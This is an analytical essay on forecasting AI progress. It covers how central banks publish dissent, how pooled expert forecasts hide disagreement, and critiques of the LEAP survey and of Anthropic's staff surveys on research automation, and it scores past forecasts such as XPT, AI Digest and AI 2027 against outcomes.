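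The executive board of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes a forecast and a path for future interest rates, and members who disagree can enter a reservation under their own names. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor from 2007 to 2013, did so repeatedly because he wanted lower rates and a lower path. Inflation later fell well below the bank's 2% target, and in 2015 the bank cut its main rate below zero. Svensson's preferred policy might have had harmful effects of its own, but readers could find out who had warned that rates were too high without the ten-year wait they face at the Federal Reserve.

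The Bank of England's nine policymakers publish a joint forecast, which represents their best collective judgement, but they vote on interest rates individually and by name. Since November 2025 each has also explained their vote in a short signed statement. A member can therefore accept the joint forecast and still show readers that they disagree with colleagues about what it implies for interest rates.

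The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting after inflation rose much further than it had expected. The Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) presents his review, which made 12 recommendations. Bernanke proposed that the Bank replace its "fan charts", which surround the central forecast with shaded bands of probability, and publish alternative scenarios. In *Managing the present, shaping the future* (Lombardelli, 2024), the deputy governor responsible for monetary policy set out how the Bank would carry out the recommendations.

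Scenarios help a committee whose members disagree about how the economy works. If some members think high inflation will fade by itself and others think it will persist, the Bank can publish what it would expect in each case without first settling the argument. The members still have to decide which scenarios to include, so they will leave out any possibility that none of them takes seriously.

The Bank's large errors do not show that negotiation made its forecasts worse. Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. Hardly anyone had predicted the rise in inflation, so if the committee had published nine separate forecasts, all of them might well have missed it too.

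### A range that everyone can accept

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent for AI to the IPCC's work. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

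This range avoids the mistake in the sea-level forecast, since it includes the outcome that is hardest to model. But it is so broad that almost nothing that happens before 2030 could prove it wrong. The AI Futures Project's dates and LEAP's much later ones both fit inside it. An official deciding how much to spend on preparing for dramatic acceleration needs to know whether the experts give it a 2% or a 40% chance, and "plausible" could mean either.

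The report could be more informative even if its writers did not agree on a probability. Each writer could privately divide 100% among the three outcomes, and the report could chart the spread of answers. If half gave acceleration 5% and the other half gave it 50%, readers would learn that the shared wording concealed a large disagreement. Governments might be less comfortable endorsing such a chart than a sentence that everyone accepts.

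### Targets and forecasts

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target the company intends to meet, not a forecast of how likely it is to do so. Managers often set ambitious targets to make people work faster.

Suppose a company's leaders believe they have a 30% chance of success by March 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. They could honestly announce March 2028 as their target even though their median forecast is the end of 2029. A reader who added the target to a list of medians would make the pooled date too early. Sam Altman's warning that OpenAI might fail completely does not help much in estimating the odds, because he could have said the same whether he thought the chance of success was 30% or 70%.

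Even so, the target contains some information. OpenAI knows about experiments that it has not published, and it is unlikely to spend money and computing power on something its leaders consider hopeless. Announcing the date may also help OpenAI succeed sooner by attracting staff and investors. To turn the target into a forecast, OpenAI would have to publish the probability of meeting it and a definition of an automated researcher that outsiders could apply.

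Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, by contrast, is a forecast, since the company was describing what it expected to happen. Readers still have to guess how confident it was. Forecasts also become harder to check when an institution changes their terms, as Anthropic did when it changed the research threshold it had expected models to cross soon.

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it asked whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, it asked whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether automation was dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The new threshold may define the danger better. But a later model could fall short of it and still fulfil the original prediction, so readers cannot use the company's newer assessments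 to score that prediction.

### Whether forecasts follow an employer's wishes

An AI company has a financial interest in what people believe about AI, so its forecasts might reflect what it wants. Economists have tested for this kind of bias. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2009) cites a study by Ito (1990), which found that forecasters at Japanese firms expected exchange rates that would help their employers. Those at exporters expected a weaker yen than those at other firms did, and those at importers expected a stronger one.

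Ashiya looked for the same pattern in forecasts of Japanese economic growth. He used 26 years of forecasts by 53 institutions, which a publisher had printed under the institutions' names. The institutions were 19 banks, 12 securities firms, eight trading companies, seven insurers and seven research institutions. Companies in the first four industries sell more when the economy grows quickly, while research institutions have less at stake. If forecasters predicted what their employers wanted, the research institutions should have been the most pessimistic.

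They were instead significantly more optimistic than the other institutions. Banks were significantly more pessimistic about the coming year, although they should have wanted strong growth. Ashiya concluded that the data did not support the idea that institutions forecast what they hope will happen.

The desire for attention explained the results better. Research institutions, which benefit most from publicity, made the forecasts furthest from the consensus. Trading companies, which use forecasts only for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus when forecasting the coming year. Their errors were significantly smaller than the other institutions'. Research institutions had the largest errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results match what Laster and colleagues found among American firms.

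Ashiya compared each institution with the average of the others, so he could not have detected a bias that all of them shared. If every large AI company benefits from the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, their forecasts could all be too early and still agree with each other. Comparing them with outsiders' forecasts would not show whether the companies are biased, since employees may expect earlier dates because they know more.

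An AI company that forecasts a date ten years away can benefit from the forecast long before anyone can score it, whereas growth forecasters' errors soon become known. Ito's result shows that some forecasters lean towards their employers' interests even when the outcomes arrive quickly.

An AI company could have reasons both to predict rapid progress in general and to judge that its latest model has not yet reached the threshold for danger. Forecasting early dates can attract investors and recruits, and help persuade governments that the company's work is important. But if the company concludes that a model it is about to release is dangerous, it could face expensive safeguards or a delay.

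Anthropic's statements about Opus 4.6 fit this description, since it judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold and expected that other models soon might. An unbiased company watching its models improve quickly could have said the same. Anthropic also reduced what it stood to gain from a favourable answer. It had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and to meet the standard required of models that cross the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement.

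### Asking a laboratory's own staff

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out the capability that worried the company. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey asking 16 technical employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

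At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Some of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with these, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and said that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

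That summary was not quite accurate. METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. After the follow-up, therefore, 15 employees gave a probability below 50% and one employee's answer was unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

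Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can also bias the result. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model could replace a researcher and 12 think it could not, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people will then answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three yes answers instead of four, because it missed the person who answered no by mistake. Contacting everyone would have corrected both kinds of error.

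METR thought the available answers were a more serious problem. The lowest category was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had given the model a 40% chance of replacing a researcher, the survey would still have recorded no one who considered it likely, even though a 40% chance does not rule it out. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

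The questionnaire may also have encouraged low answers. It told employees that the company would use the results to rule the capability in or out, and the table with the main question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that employees can reliably judge how AI affects their own work. Software developers had misjudged this in an earlier METR experiment.

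Employees could also feel pressure to agree with each other or with the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw a clear potential for groupthink. METR also thought people might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire, but it found no sign of strong pressure in the conversation summaries Anthropic provided. An outside organisation could reduce the problem by following up with every participant and giving the company only the final answers, without names.

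Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which limited METR's independence, but Anthropic allowed publication and removed nothing.

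Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people for Mythos Preview, but this time it did not ask them to clarify their answers.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it could do so within three months | 3 called it likely | 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | With the five people above | None |
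| Result that Anthropic emphasised | 0 of 16 | The original answers |

The original answers hardly changed between the two surveys, going from 5 of 16 (31%) to at most 5 of 18 (28%), even though Mythos Preview was the more capable model. The results in the last row rise from zero to as many as five people, but only the first survey included a follow-up. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would have lowered the second set of figures too, but only holding one could confirm this. Samples this small could easily hide a real change, and the two surveys may not have reached the same people.

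For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the survey less weight. It concluded that the model could not replace its researchers mainly because of the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, which was based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. The company admitted that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, and published examples of the model's mistakes to illustrate it. For Opus 5, Anthropic also relied mainly on experience of using the model, and reported no staff survey.

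## Disagreement and uncertainty in a pooled forecast

A pooled forecast can hide how much the forecasters disagree, as can an institution's single estimate. If a panel's combined forecast for AGI ranges from 2030 to 2050, each panelist may be unsure of the date, or each may be confident of a different date.

### Two sources of spread

Suppose an organiser picks a panelist at random and then draws a date *X* at random from that panelist's probability distribution. Doing this many times reproduces the linear pool, the average of everyone's probabilities. Let *μᵢ* be the mean of panelist *i*'s distribution, *σᵢ*² its variance and *m* the mean of the pool. The distance from the date to the pooled mean has two parts:

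*X* − *m* = (*X* − *μᵢ*) + (*μᵢ* − *m*)

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, which averages zero because each panelist's dates lie on average at that panelist's own mean. Averaging the rest gives

total variance = average of *σᵢ*² + variance of the *μᵢ*

The average of *σᵢ*² measures how unsure the panelists are, and the variance of the *μᵢ* measures how much they disagree. The table shows two panels of four people whose individual forecasts are bell curves.

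| | Unsure people who agree | Two confident camps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean dates | 2040 for all four | 2032 for two, 2048 for two |
| Each person's standard deviation | 10 years | 6 years |
| Average individual variance | 100 | 36 |
| Variance of the means | 0 | 64 |
| Total variance | 100 | 100 |
| Pooled median | 2040 | 2040 |

A pooled forecast with a median of 2040 and a standard deviation of ten years could come from a panel split into two camps or from one whose members agree, and those two figures alone don't show which. A planner should treat the two cases differently. If the panel is split, it is worth asking why, because one camp may know something the other doesn't. If the members already agree, the planner would probably learn more from new evidence than from further discussion.

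The planner also learns more about the divided panel as time passes. The early camp gives a 9% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2040, while the late camp gives 91%. If AGI has not arrived by then, a planner who had trusted both camps equally should trust the late camp about ten times as much as the early one.

The pooled probability on a yes-no question does not show how far people disagree. The linear pool is 60% if two people both give an event a 60% chance, and also if one says 30% and the other 90%. The variance of a yes-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the total is 0.24 in both cases. When both people say 60%, all of it is individual uncertainty. When they say 30% and 90%, 0.15 is individual uncertainty and 0.09 is disagreement. Because the total depends only on the pooled probability, readers need to see some of the individual answers to learn how much of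 it is disagreement.

### Who answers LEAP, and how

LEAP, the source of the 2050 date for AGI, is one of the few AI surveys that measure both parts of the variance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one of them were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

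The organisers looked for experts whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited academics, technical staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. They also asked each invitee to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should help bring in opposing views.

Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and their main results hardly changed. Reweighting cannot show whether the laboratory employees who responded think like their colleagues who didn't.

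The median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey, which has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. Some panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the pooled forecasts on those questions may leave out the people who know most.

For a quantity such as AI's share of electricity use, panelists usually give the three values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The headline figure is the median of the experts' middle values. To measure the spread, the researchers fit a curve to each person's three values and combine the curves in a linear pool. They acknowledge that this may not be the most accurate way to pool forecasts, but it preserves the full range of opinion.

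The reports give the quartiles of the experts' answers, plot the pooled distributions and quote from the written reasons without naming anyone.

### What LEAP found about disagreement

Across all the questions that let experts state a range, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. The standard deviation of the experts' mean forecasts was therefore about as large as that of a typical expert's own forecast.

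In one question, experts forecast the share of US sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The median answer was 25%. A quarter of the experts put their central forecast at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Disagreement among the experts accounted for 52% of the variance.

The published results contain three kinds of range, which are easy to confuse because the numbers are so similar:

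| Range | AI-assisted share of US work hours, 2030 | AI-discovered share of new-drug sales, 2040 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9–30% | 10–50% | Disagreement |
| Median lower quartile to median upper quartile | 9–28% | 10–43% | A typical expert's uncertainty |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% | 8.4–53.8% | Both |

On the drug question, a typical expert's own range spans most of the gap between the lowest and highest quarters of the panel. Many experts whose central forecasts differ would therefore not be very surprised if someone on the other side turned out to be right.

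The same distinction matters for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. If the institute summarised these answers in the same way as the others, the 26-year gap describes a typical expert's uncertainty. The experts' individual medians could be much closer together or much further apart.

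The even split is an average, and the balance varies by question. Disagreement made up 59% of the variance for AI-discovered drugs in 2027, but 47% for the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. The split also depends on the fitted curves, because panelists don't specify the shape of their forecasts below the 25% point or above the 75% point. A curve with longer tails would raise the share due to individual uncertainty, even with the same answers from panelists. Some of the disagreement could also come from experts exaggerating their views, though the panel's anonymity and accuracy prizes give them less reason to do so.

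### Disagreement that comes from the question

People who agree about the future can still give different answers if they are asked different questions. The AI Impacts surveys can measure this effect because they assign question wordings to respondents at random. Forecasts of when AI could do all tasks and when it could do all occupations were 69 years apart, whereas the forecast for all tasks had moved by 13 years since the previous survey, in 2022.

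An organiser who pools answers to differently worded questions could mistake the effect of the wording for disagreement. Suppose that everyone on a panel has the same beliefs, but half of them name the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. If this moves their mean dates 17 years apart, as it moved the medians in the AI Impacts survey, the forecasters' means would have a standard deviation of 8.5 years, all of it due to the wording. The organiser could avoid this by measuring disagreement separately for each wording.

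Respondents can also read the same wording differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about schoolchildren's use of AI because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

The LEAP survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would eventually choose each as the best description. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the paper first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that predicting how a panel will vote is different from predicting how AI will develop.

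Suppose Fay and Gus each give rapid progress a 25% chance. Fay expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. LEAP scores this kind of answer by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the possible results:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

Gus expects the panel to judge less reliably, with 60% choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 30% if it isn't. His best answer is 37.5%, ten points above Fay's, although they agree about AI.

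Forecasters who disagree about the chance of rapid progress can also give the same answer to the question. Hal gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but he expects 75% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 25% to choose it if it doesn't. His best answer is therefore 27.5%, the same as Fay's.

Few respondents are likely to have made such calculations. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and its announcement of the project, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question by saying that it can count a vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast AI has progressed. It also said the mistake had no large effect on the paper's main findings, and titotal accepted that the other results still stand. He suggested asking panelists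 for their own probability of rapid progress as well as a forecast of the vote.

The answer options can also hide disagreement. A commenter on titotal's post objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expect much less progress by 2030 still have to choose "slow", the same answer as panelists who think that scenario describes 2030 well.

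### When agreement is misleading

*Prompting for Policy* (2025) gives an extreme example of forecasters who agree closely and are still wrong. It compares forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation by economists and by a language model instructed to answer as many different people. The middle half of the simulated people's answers mostly spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the spread among the human forecasters.

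Even so, the simulated panel was often about as accurate as the human one, with identical errors in seven of 16 comparisons. For growth two years ahead, its average error was 0.60 points, compared with 0.90 for the humans. But its errors were hundreds of times larger than they would have been if its near-unanimity had reflected near-certainty.

Asking each person for a full distribution can help, because people can allow for an error they might all be making. Suppose every panelist extrapolates from the same trend and expects a milestone in 2032, with a standard deviation of three years. They then consider the possibility that the trend will break. Each gives this a 20% chance and, if it happens, expects the milestone around 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance of each person's forecast becomes

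0.8 × 3² + 0.2 × 10² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 18² ≈ 79

The last term comes from the 18 years between the two expected dates. The standard deviation rises from three years to nearly nine, although the panelists still agree completely. A measure of only the differences between their forecasts would be zero both before and after. The panelists' individual ranges may also be too narrow, since everyone may give the shared error too low a probability or not think of it at all.

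In the spring of 2026, LEAP's groups may all have underestimated AI progress. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured a system at just over three hours before the survey closed.

### Tracing a gap to its premises

Forecasters who publish their premises along with their names let readers see why they disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same AI Futures Project model but enter their own estimates. Broadly, the model projects the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates when that length will be enough for an Automated Coder. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about how quickly the length will grow or what length is enough.

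In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about 27 months away and Lifland's about 51 months. A simplified calculation shows how much their premises must differ to produce this gap. Suppose both start from the same current task length and expect it to double every four months. Kokotajlo then expects 27 ÷ 4 = 6.75 doublings before the milestone, and Lifland expects 51 ÷ 4 = 12.75. The six extra doublings mean that the task length Lifland requires is 2⁶ = 64 times Kokotajlo's.

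The table shows other combinations that produce the same dates. The doubling times are illustrative and are not the two men's own estimates.

| Kokotajlo's doubling time | Lifland's doubling time | Length of task Lifland requires, relative to Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 64 times as long |
| 4 months | 5 months | About 11 times as long |
| 4 months | About 7.6 months | The same |

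Evidence on these premises would arrive at different times. Measurements over the next year can show whether the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every four months or every seven or eight. The required task length is harder to learn, because nobody will know it for certain until a company can replace its software engineers with AI. A reader who saw only two dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, without the forecasters' names would not know which of these questions to follow.

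The full model is more complicated, partly because it allows AI to speed up AI research. Adjustments outside the model, such as when Kokotajlo later deferred to Lifland, can also make their dates agree more closely than their premises do.

The published premises help readers more here than the forecasters' names do. A panel could publish premises under code numbers, but readers could not then question the forecasters directly.

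### What a pool can publish without names

A chart of each forecaster's central forecast and range, like the one AI Impacts plotted for an unnamed sample, would show whether the forecasters form two confident camps or are all unsure.

Forecasters' written reasons can show whether they disagree because they have different evidence or because they read the same evidence differently. In LEAP's first survey, one expert argued that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another described the progress of roughly the same period as immense and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems. Both had seen the same events, so more information about those years would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

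Organisers often group panelists by profession, but this may not show who disagrees with whom. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* also reports similar medians across broader groups. The median date by which three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion was the end of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. Members of the same group may still have disagreed with each other.

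An organiser could instead look for clusters of people who give similar answers to several questions. Clustering methods can find groups even in random data, so the organiser should check whether the groups still differ on new questions. The clusters also have to be large enough to protect their members' anonymity.

Linking each forecaster's answers can show whether they disagree about AI progress or about its economic effects. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress has a 25% chance and that growth will be 2% without it. If progress is rapid, one expects 8% growth and the other expects 3%, so their overall forecasts are 3.5% and 2.25%. A third economist agrees with the first about growth in both cases but gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance, and so also forecasts 2.25% overall. The second and third economists give the same overall forecast, but the second disagrees with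 the first about the effect of rapid progress, while the third disagrees about how likely it is.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also asked for economic forecasts, both overall and in particular scenarios. Together, these answers make it possible to separate the reasons their economic forecasts differ. The researchers concluded that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how quickly AI will progress.

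About 69% of the variance in experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2050 came from each expert's own uncertainty within a given scenario, and 26% came from disagreement between experts within a scenario. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for less than 1%. For the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounted for about 52%.

The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, which weakens the conclusion for 2050. Two people who agree about 2030 may expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and this calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. For growth in 2030, where this problem hardly arises, disagreement within scenarios still accounted for about 16% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios for less than 1%.

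Linking each person's answers over time can also reveal opposing changes that an average hides. LEAP has twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Over nine months, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their expected rating by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

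## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Most pooled forecasts scored so far underestimated AI progress. Well-known people who made bold public predictions more often overestimated it. Both findings are based on a small number of questions, mostly about test scores and company revenue, and neither shows whether naming forecasters makes them more accurate.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

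XPT participants made their forecasts in 2022, and the published results give only group forecasts. Of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four were about AI systems' results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

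| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but they also considered each one unlikely. The same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be.

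Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. On these questions, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields.

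The pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Individual participants did not even beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

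Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH and MMLU, and he later ran a follow-up. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus community and Steinhardt himself made the best calibrated forecasts, and that superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different years, since Sarma and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. Steinhardt's result is one case of a named individual forecasting about as well as a large pool, though he also ran the contest.

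### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants could choose whether their names appeared beside their forecasts. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than most researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected it.

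Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about a third of those who answered each question did.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
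| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

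The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath nearly matched the result, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

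Some of the results are also uncertain. METR tested the model behind the RE-Bench score on only five of the seven tasks, and models it did not test might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, and may not have recalculated how many of the ranges contained the new figure.

The largest underestimate was for revenue. The organisers gave participants a starting figure that was outdated because its OpenAI part dated from August. Epoch AI puts the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains less than a quarter of the error, most of which came from failing to foresee that revenue would grow nearly fivefold.

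On average, participants' ranges were fairly well calibrated. About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. However, all 906 ranges concerned the same seven results, so they are weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent forecasts would be.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score of the medians was

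(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score forecasts about it.

People with short timelines were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than people with long ones. On a scale where higher is better, the mean score was −0.014 for those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 0.059 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland suggests that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" indicate that such machines are on track for 2030, the participants' median date, but participants with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone who thinks the benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work can correctly expect scores to rise quickly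 and still expect AGI to take a long time.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP's published medians have mostly been too low on the few AI questions with clear results so far. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

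A reader commented that this version of the test contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The experts were still too pessimistic, but the jump from 7% to 33% overstates how much more AI systems could do as a group, because the four earlier models had solved three problems between them.

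The panel may also have underestimated the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from about 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, already above the public's forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute cannot score the question until the year ends.

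Todd (2026), one of the panelists, compares his own forecasts with the results in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI systems had reached 94% by September. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was also too low. The best score was already well above that at the end of 2025, whether it was 33% or, as he reports, 53%. His forecast of six hours for METR's measure seemed on track in October.

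Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He partly attributes his own errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Other panelists may have reasoned similarly, in which case several of LEAP's misses came from the same mistake.

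### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* set out a detailed scenario in April 2025 under its authors' own names, and they later graded it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18.

Individual predictions varied widely:

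- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario had valuations reaching that level in June.
- The lead of the top American company over its rivals was at most two months, not three to nine.

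The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less important than AI's abilities. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for the length of coding tasks also depends on which forecast is used. Progress matched a central trajectory from the authors' model, but was only 66% as fast as the trajectory on their published graph, which contained an error.

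In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to 70–90%, and used 75% to project future dates. Faster progress explains only part of the increase, because they had stopped counting some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. They acknowledged that the public was less concerned about AI than they had predicted, at least in the survey they used. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had described happening in mid-2026.

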